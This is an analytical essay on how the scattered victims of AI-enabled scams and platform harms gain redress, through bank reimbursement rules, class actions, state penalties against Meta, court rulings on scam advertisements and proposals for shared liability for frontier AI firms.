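When Anthropic pays for a campaign for tighter regulation, critics suspect that it wants rules its rivals can't afford. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, because this costs them nothing but forces competitors to spend money. But California's 2025 law on advanced AI places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it does little to keep out start-ups. Accusations of regulatory capture can also be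 self-interested, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some that companies make.

Officials also need to know how AI systems work, and the companies know the most about them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to regulate may turn to dominant companies that have a stake in the result for expertise. One of Wei and colleagues' experts said that congressional offices with more technical staff are less likely to favour the most extreme rules. This could be because the staff have absorbed the industry's outlook, or because they can see that some proposals wouldn't work.

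In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a way to close this gap in knowledge. The government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods.

Suppose a government licensed private regulators to oversee voice-cloning services and required that the services enable no more than one scam for every 100,000 voices they copy. One regulator might insist on spoken consent, while another might scan recordings for ransom demands. The government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients exceeded the limit. It could do this without understanding the regulators' methods, but it would have to count the scams and trace each one to a service, which nobody can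 reliably do at present. If the government can't measure results, companies will choose the most lenient regulator. The plan is more promising for false citations, which testers can count, than for cloned voices or undetected astroturfing.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also favours regulation by private bodies, partly because AI companies might capture a central regulator. It adds that lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies could use such a regulator to protect themselves from AI. But under its proposal, developers could choose whether to join a private body, and those who joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. That would remove one of the few ways fraud victims can make a developer bear any of the loss.

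### Do users take the companies' side?

These companies may draw more of their power from consumers' support than from lobbying. Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, argue that politicians hesitate to regulate large platforms because consumers like the platforms and may resist rules that threaten them. In 2015, for example, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to limit the number of Uber cars. Uber added a feature to its app showing customers how long they might have to wait under his plan, and the city soon dropped the plan.

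Uber's case complicates the idea that industries win because nobody else is paying attention. The company could reach all of its many scattered customers through its app, which solved their collective-action problem for them, but the victims of a scam advertisement have no such app.

Culpepper and Thelen think this power weakens when people's interests as citizens diverge from their interests as consumers, as they did after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook users' data. TikTok's experience shows the power both failing and succeeding. In March 2024 TikTok urged its users to call Congress to oppose a bill forcing its sale, and the House passed the bill 352 to 65 six days later. But when the resulting ban took effect in January 2025, and millions of people were about to lose the app, President Trump delayed enforcing it.

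Customer loyalty should protect popular feeds and chatbots from regulation more than it protects voice-cloning services or suppliers of fake comments, which most people never use. That loyalty may also be weaker than usage suggests. The American students who wanted money to give up TikTok on their own would, on average, have paid to switch it off for everybody on campus. A politician who looked only at how often they open the app would expect them to oppose any restriction, but many might support one that applied to all of them.

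## What has created pressure on behalf of scattered victims?

A law can help scattered victims, even if they never organise, by moving their losses to companies that can prevent the harm or afford to lobby for its prevention. Since October 2024, for example, Britain has required banks to repay many customers whom fraudsters tricked into sending money. Seers reported for Reuters in 2026 that no other country requires this.

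If the grandfather had lived in Leeds and sent £9,000 by ordinary bank transfer, a UK rule would normally have required his bank to repay him within five business days. The bank could have withheld up to £100 and would have recovered half of the repayment from the fraudster's bank. The grandfather would not have needed to prove that the voice was a clone. He also would not have needed to trace the caller, which most victims of cloned voices cannot do.

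The protection has gaps. Banks don't have to repay more than £85,000 on a claim, and they can refuse customers who took too little care, unless a vulnerability made it hard for those customers to protect themselves. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or cash handed to a courier.

### How banks treated customers and strangers

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Britain's payments regulator commissioned, describes how much banks repaid victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams before the rule. In these scams, customers are deceived into transferring the money themselves. Many major banks had signed a voluntary code, and in 2023 its members repaid 68 per cent of what their own customers lost. Firms outside the code repaid 17 per cent, excluding TSB, which offered its own refund guarantee and repaid about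 80 per cent. The banks that received the stolen money generally repaid nothing, whether or not they had signed.

A scam victim is a customer of the bank that sends the money and a stranger to the bank that receives it. Most banks play both roles every day. When no law required them to repay victims, they repaid much of the loss as the sending bank and almost none as the receiving bank. This fits the hypothesis about customers and strangers well, and the comparison is cleaner than most because the harm is the same in both cases. It is still imperfect because the victim's own bank also has a better chance to warn him before he pays.

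The rule affected receiving banks most. A bank that let a fraudster open an account used to lose nothing when stolen money arrived there, but it now pays half of every refund.

The share of scam losses that banks repaid rose from 54 to 65 per cent. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports 88 per cent because it counts only losses that qualify under the rule. Victims' chances of repayment still depend on where they bank. Frontier Economics found repayment rates between 21 and 94 per cent at different firms, though some of this range comes from differences in how firms keep records.

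### Did the rule reduce fraud?

The value of these scams was about 21 per cent lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year, according to Frontier Economics. The rule applied to every bank at once, which left no unaffected group, so Frontier Economics compared firms with a lot of fraud, which had the most to lose from the rule, with firms that had little. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by between 52 and 94 per cent, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23 per cent.

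This is good evidence, but firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to improve in the next even without a change in the law. Banks also told the evaluators that the rule had made them act sooner or do more, for example by holding suspicious payments and monitoring incoming transfers. The rule probably caused a good part of the fall, though nobody can say how much.

Since October 2023, the regulator had also published how much fraud each large banking group suffered and how much it repaid. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that badly ranked banks lost more customers afterwards, and banks did not describe the rankings as a main reason for investing in prevention. So even where the victims were customers who could look up their bank's record, the threat of losing them did much less to make banks prevent fraud than having to pay half the reimbursement.

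The banks' figures seem to contradict the evaluation, but the two count scams at different points. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, reports that losses rose by 19 per cent in 2025. It counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. Someone who put money into a fake investment in 2023 and discovered the fraud in 2025 therefore appears in the banks' figures for 2025. UK Finance replies, fairly, that counting scams by payment date misses slow frauds that nobody has reported yet.

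Delay explains the latest increase less well. In the first half of 2026 losses rose by another 22 per cent, to £316 million, and cases by 25 per cent, to 138,345, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). About 69 per cent of the cases were purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods that usually don't arrive, and most buyers notice that within weeks. If purchase scams had not increased, all other kinds combined would have had to almost triple to produce the rise in cases. Fraud has therefore probably started to grow again, though it might have grown faster without the rule.

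### Careless customers, delayed payments and displaced fraud

Economists worry that people who expect a refund will take less care. So far there is little sign of this in Britain. Banks have rejected only 3 per cent of claims because the customer was careless, and in a January 2025 survey only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the policy, so most could not have become careless because of it. But banks say carelessness is hard to prove, so the low rejection rate doesn't show that nearly all victims were careful. Carelessness could also grow if more people learn about the policy.

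Frontier Economics estimates that the policies cost banks between £44 million and £56 million a year in prevention and administration. Banks spent about the same on refunds as before, because they repaid a larger share of smaller total losses.

| What the estimate includes | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|
| The £73 million fall in fraud, minus banks' extra costs | £17 million to £29 million |
| The same, minus the regulator's earlier estimate for delayed payments (£6 million to £25 million) | −£8 million to £23 million |
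| The first row, plus slow scams not yet reported (£18 million) and minus all growth in scams using payments abroad (£39 million) | −£4 million to £8 million |

The first row includes the whole fall in fraud as a benefit of the rule. If the rule caused less than about 60 per cent of that fall, the benefits in that row would be smaller than even the lower estimate of costs. On the other hand, Frontier Economics thinks that AI and the growth of online payments would have increased fraud without the rule, and it does not put a money value on the distress victims avoided. Financially, the policy may have come close to breaking even. Customers, who gain about £73 million a year from higher refunds and fewer losses, have done much better from it than banks.

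Scams using payments abroad grew from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, which suggests that some fraudsters moved to payments that banks don't have to reimburse. The consumer group Which? also points to sharp increases in scams that use transfers within the same bank, which the scheme doesn't cover either. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since early 2023, before the regulator completed the rule.

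Extra checks can also stop honest payments. Banks have focused these checks on riskier transfers, and use of Britain's instant payment system has continued to grow. Small firms find the costs harder to bear. At one firm, the rise in annual refunds equalled 2.6 per cent of revenue, and some firms warn that banks may close the accounts of customers who seem risky.

### A new lobby against scams

British banks now repay scam victims more than £400 million a year, which gives them a strong reason to care where scams begin. Scams that start on online platforms account for 58 per cent of cases and a third of losses, and those that start on telephone networks account for 16 per cent of cases and another third of losses. UK Finance wants Britain's communications regulator to impose stricter duties on platforms with high-risk advertising, and it wants marketplaces to verify sellers. Technology and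 telephone companies might also have to contribute money.

Banks would benefit from blaming somebody else even if they could do more themselves, so their account of the problem needs checking. To help with this, the Payment Systems Regulator promises in *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use. But without having to organise, the victims of scam advertising now have an ally in the banks, which have lobbyists and detailed records of each loss.

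### How other governments divide the loss

| | Who repays the victim | Would it cover the grandfather's transfer? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The sending and receiving banks, half each | Usually | In force since October 2024 |
| European Union | The customer's bank, if the fraudster posed as that bank | No | Final vote due on 14 December 2026 |
| Singapore | A bank or telephone company that failed a listed duty, in certain phishing scams | No | In force since December 2024 |
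| Australia | A bank, telephone company or platform that failed its duties | Only if one of them had | Act passed in February 2025; detailed duties depend on further rules for each industry |

The European rule is narrower than the British one. Banks will have to refund customers deceived by someone who posed as the bank and used a channel that appeared to be the bank's, such as its telephone number, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). A payment to someone posing as a relative does not qualify. National governments have already adopted the text by 27 votes to none, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). It will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so victims are unlikely to benefit before autumn 2028.

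Europe goes further than Britain on platforms. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a platform that is told about fraudulent content and fails to remove it will be liable to banks that have refunded the victims. A bank that has refunded 5,000 people can bring one large claim with good records, which none of the 5,000 could have done alone. But the bank has a claim only if it has made refunds, and someone who transfers savings to a fake investment scheme after seeing a deepfake advertisement will usually have no right to one. The rule may therefore do little about the type of advertising that has brought Meta the most criticism.

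European law already gives victims a strong position when they did not authorise a payment. In October, the EU's highest court considered the case of a Polish woman who had typed her bank login into a fake website and lost about €700. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026), a bank must refund such a payment at once, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent. It can then try to recover the money, but it has to prove the negligence. Few customers or banks would want to sue over €700, and under this ruling the bank must decide whether a case is worth bringing.

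### Joining small claims together

Class actions can also make scattered losses worth pursuing. A few victims sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. If a million people have each lost $50, a lawyer who would receive a quarter of the $50 million has a reason to spend several million dollars on the case. American class actions for damages usually include everyone who does not opt out, so they can help people who never noticed the harm.

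Class actions work best when one decision by one company hurt everybody in the same way. Voice-cloning scams fit badly, because each victim heard a different call from a fraudster who may have used a different program. Companies can also require customers to waive class actions in their terms of service, but these waivers don't bind people who were never customers and so never accepted the terms.

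State attorneys general can sue a company for deceiving the state's residents without any victim joining the lawsuit. They can ask for a penalty for each violation, even if no resident can prove a loss. Under New Mexico's consumer law, the penalty can reach $5,000 for each wilful violation. These penalties make it expensive for a company to deceive many people, even if each is harmed too little to sue.

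In September 2026 a New Mexico jury decided that Meta had misled consumers about Facebook's privacy practices and content policies, after a trial that was mostly about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, according to MediaPost's *Jury Finds Meta Deceived Users About Privacy, Content Moderation* (2026). A judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion, as Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports. That is about $12,000 for every person in the state and 25 times the most that Meta's staff had expected to pay in fines over scam advertising.

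The case is evidence of what a small state can do with an ordinary consumer law, although it concerned what Meta told people about their data, not AI, and an appeal court could still reduce or cancel the sum. If companies believed there was even a 5 per cent chance of such an order over scam advertising, they would have to count an expected cost of $1.25 billion. But this order came eight years after the scandal became public, and a manager may not worry much about a penalty that will arrive after she has left.

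### The trials over feeds, and the dispute over immunity

The first jury verdicts on social media design came in March 2026. A Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed addictive products, and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about children's safety. The companies disputed the verdicts, so these sums are not final.

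Meta can easily afford the $6 million Los Angeles verdict, but the verdict matters because the court chose the case to test many similar ones. The cases share evidence, although each claimant has her own injuries. If 2,000 other claimants each won as much, the total would be $12 billion. Even a modest chance of losing that much could justify redesigning a feed, which a lawsuit by only one person could not.

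Technology companies' main defence in the United States is Section 230, a 1996 law that generally shields platforms from liability for what other people post. The young woman's lawyers argued that the companies' own design choices had hurt her. Opponents of scam advertising make a similar distinction. In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America told a judge that the law does not give Meta sweeping immunity, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). Later that month, Facebook users asked a federal appeal court to let their case continue, arguing that Meta can keep scammers away, as MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026) reports.

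AI may weaken the companies' position. When a fraudster writes an advertisement and Meta displays it, the content is clearly someone else's. That is less clear if Meta's own tool wrote the slogan and generated the smiling faces, as Meta offered to do for the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz.

In September 2026 a German court held Meta responsible for fraudsters' advertisements, according to The News International's *Meta hit by German court ruling over fake ads* (2026). The fraudsters had used the name of a financial website and the face of its founder to promote fake investments. The company behind the website reported nearly 260 violations in August 2024, and Meta took up to 62 days to remove some of the content. The court ordered Meta to remove such advertisements and pay damages, reasoning that Meta controls its advertising too closely to use the protection European law gives passive hosts.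 Meta must also disclose details of the advertisements and what it earned from them, which could help other victims. Meta disagrees with the ruling and can appeal.

Liability of this kind can make a platform remove too many advertisements. If an advertisement earns a platform $50 and a scam would cost it $9,000 in damages, the platform profits most by removing any advertisement with more than about a 0.6 per cent chance of being fraudulent. Of every 100 advertisements with a 1 per cent chance, it would remove 99 honest ones to stop one scam. A dishonest business could also report its competitors. Verifying advertisers in advance reduces this problem because it gives the platform better evidence than a complaint. A rule that makes the platform liable only if it ignored a well-supported report also helps.

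### Who started these cases?

Only some of those who started these cases were political entrepreneurs in Wilson's sense, acting on behalf of other people.

New Mexico's attorney general is the closest match, an elected official who can win votes by fighting a famous company and can use the state's lawyers to do it. Which? is another good match. In 2016 it used a special legal power to make a formal complaint about bank-transfer scams, which eventually led to the voluntary code and then the reimbursement rule. Like Consumer Reports in the United States, Which? already had members and money.

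The German website owner was protecting his own name and business. His loss was large, he knew about it, and he could identify the company publishing the advertisements. The people who lost their savings to the same advertisements had none of these advantages, and they benefit from his case only while fraudsters keep using his face. The young woman in Los Angeles also sued over her own injury, and her lawyers had a financial reason to help her. Parents whose children had died brought some of the related cases. Compensation hardly explains their years of campaigning, and they have been effective partly because nobody suspects them of acting for money.

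Journalists seldom have the power to punish a company, but others often rely on their reporting to make a case against one. Members of Congress who questioned Meta about scams relied on documents Reuters obtained. This makes the pressure rather fragile. If nobody had leaked the documents, Congress would have known much less about Meta's victims, even though there would have been just as many of them.

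All these victims had an identifiable injury, such as a child's death, a face used without permission or the loss of £9,000. Nobody has brought a comparable case for people slightly harmed by undetected astroturfing or a flattering chatbot. Someone may still bring one, but an entrepreneur needs a victim to present to a jury.

### When does insurance make firms more careful?

An insurer improves safety when it can see how careful a firm is and sets the premium accordingly. In the earlier example of a voice-cloning service, a consent check costs the company $228,000 a year in lost subscribers. If the check reduced its liability premium from $500,000 to $200,000, the company would save money by adding it, without any regulator having to understand the technology. But a company that victims can rarely sue won't buy much insurance.

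Insurers have their own reasons to exclude AI from ordinary policies. They have few past claims from which to calculate a price, courts haven't settled who is liable when a model, an application and a user all contribute to a loss, and many customers may depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If their accidents are unrelated, it will pay about $10 million a year and almost never more than $20 million. If all the firms use one model that fails for everybody at once, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, a loss few insurers could survive.

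Damages can also exceed everything a firm owns. If a developer with $10 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million. Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that the other leading AI companies pay the rest. He takes the idea from American state funds in which insurers cover the debts of a failed competitor. Victims would receive more, and each company would have a reason to watch the others, share safety tools and perhaps form a joint insurance fund, as some large law firms have.

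Sharing the bill could make a careless firm more careless, since its rivals will pay for part of the damage. Friedman answers that the firm already leaves that part to its victims, who can't monitor it, whereas its rivals can. He would also usually make the firm spend all its own money first. His answer is reasonable, but the firm that causes the harm still bears only a tenth of it, so the result depends on how well competitors can inspect and influence one another. Friedman would also set each company's share using measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. These measure size more than care, so a large, careful company might pay more than a small, reckless one.

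The proposal is meant for catastrophes, and as Friedman acknowledges, it has no effect unless courts hold the first firm liable. It could not help the grandfather, because his problem is finding someone to sue.

### Restraint that nobody ordered

Some companies protect strangers even when it puts them at a disadvantage, which a simple theory of concentrated gains and scattered losses does not predict. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, and the model performed worse as a result. This protects potential victims of hackers, most of whom will never be Moonshot's customers.

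A developer can also have selfish reasons for such restraint. A major attack that used its model might frighten business customers or lead governments to restrict the company.

If Moonshot acted for reasons like these, it was responding to expected counter-pressure, much as TSB's refund guarantee may have been meant to attract customers. If its staff simply didn't want to help criminals, the theory has to allow for conscience, as it does for people who donate to save a forest. We can't tell these motives apart from one case. A better test would be whether Moonshot makes the same choice when it is losing customers to a competitor's unrestricted model.
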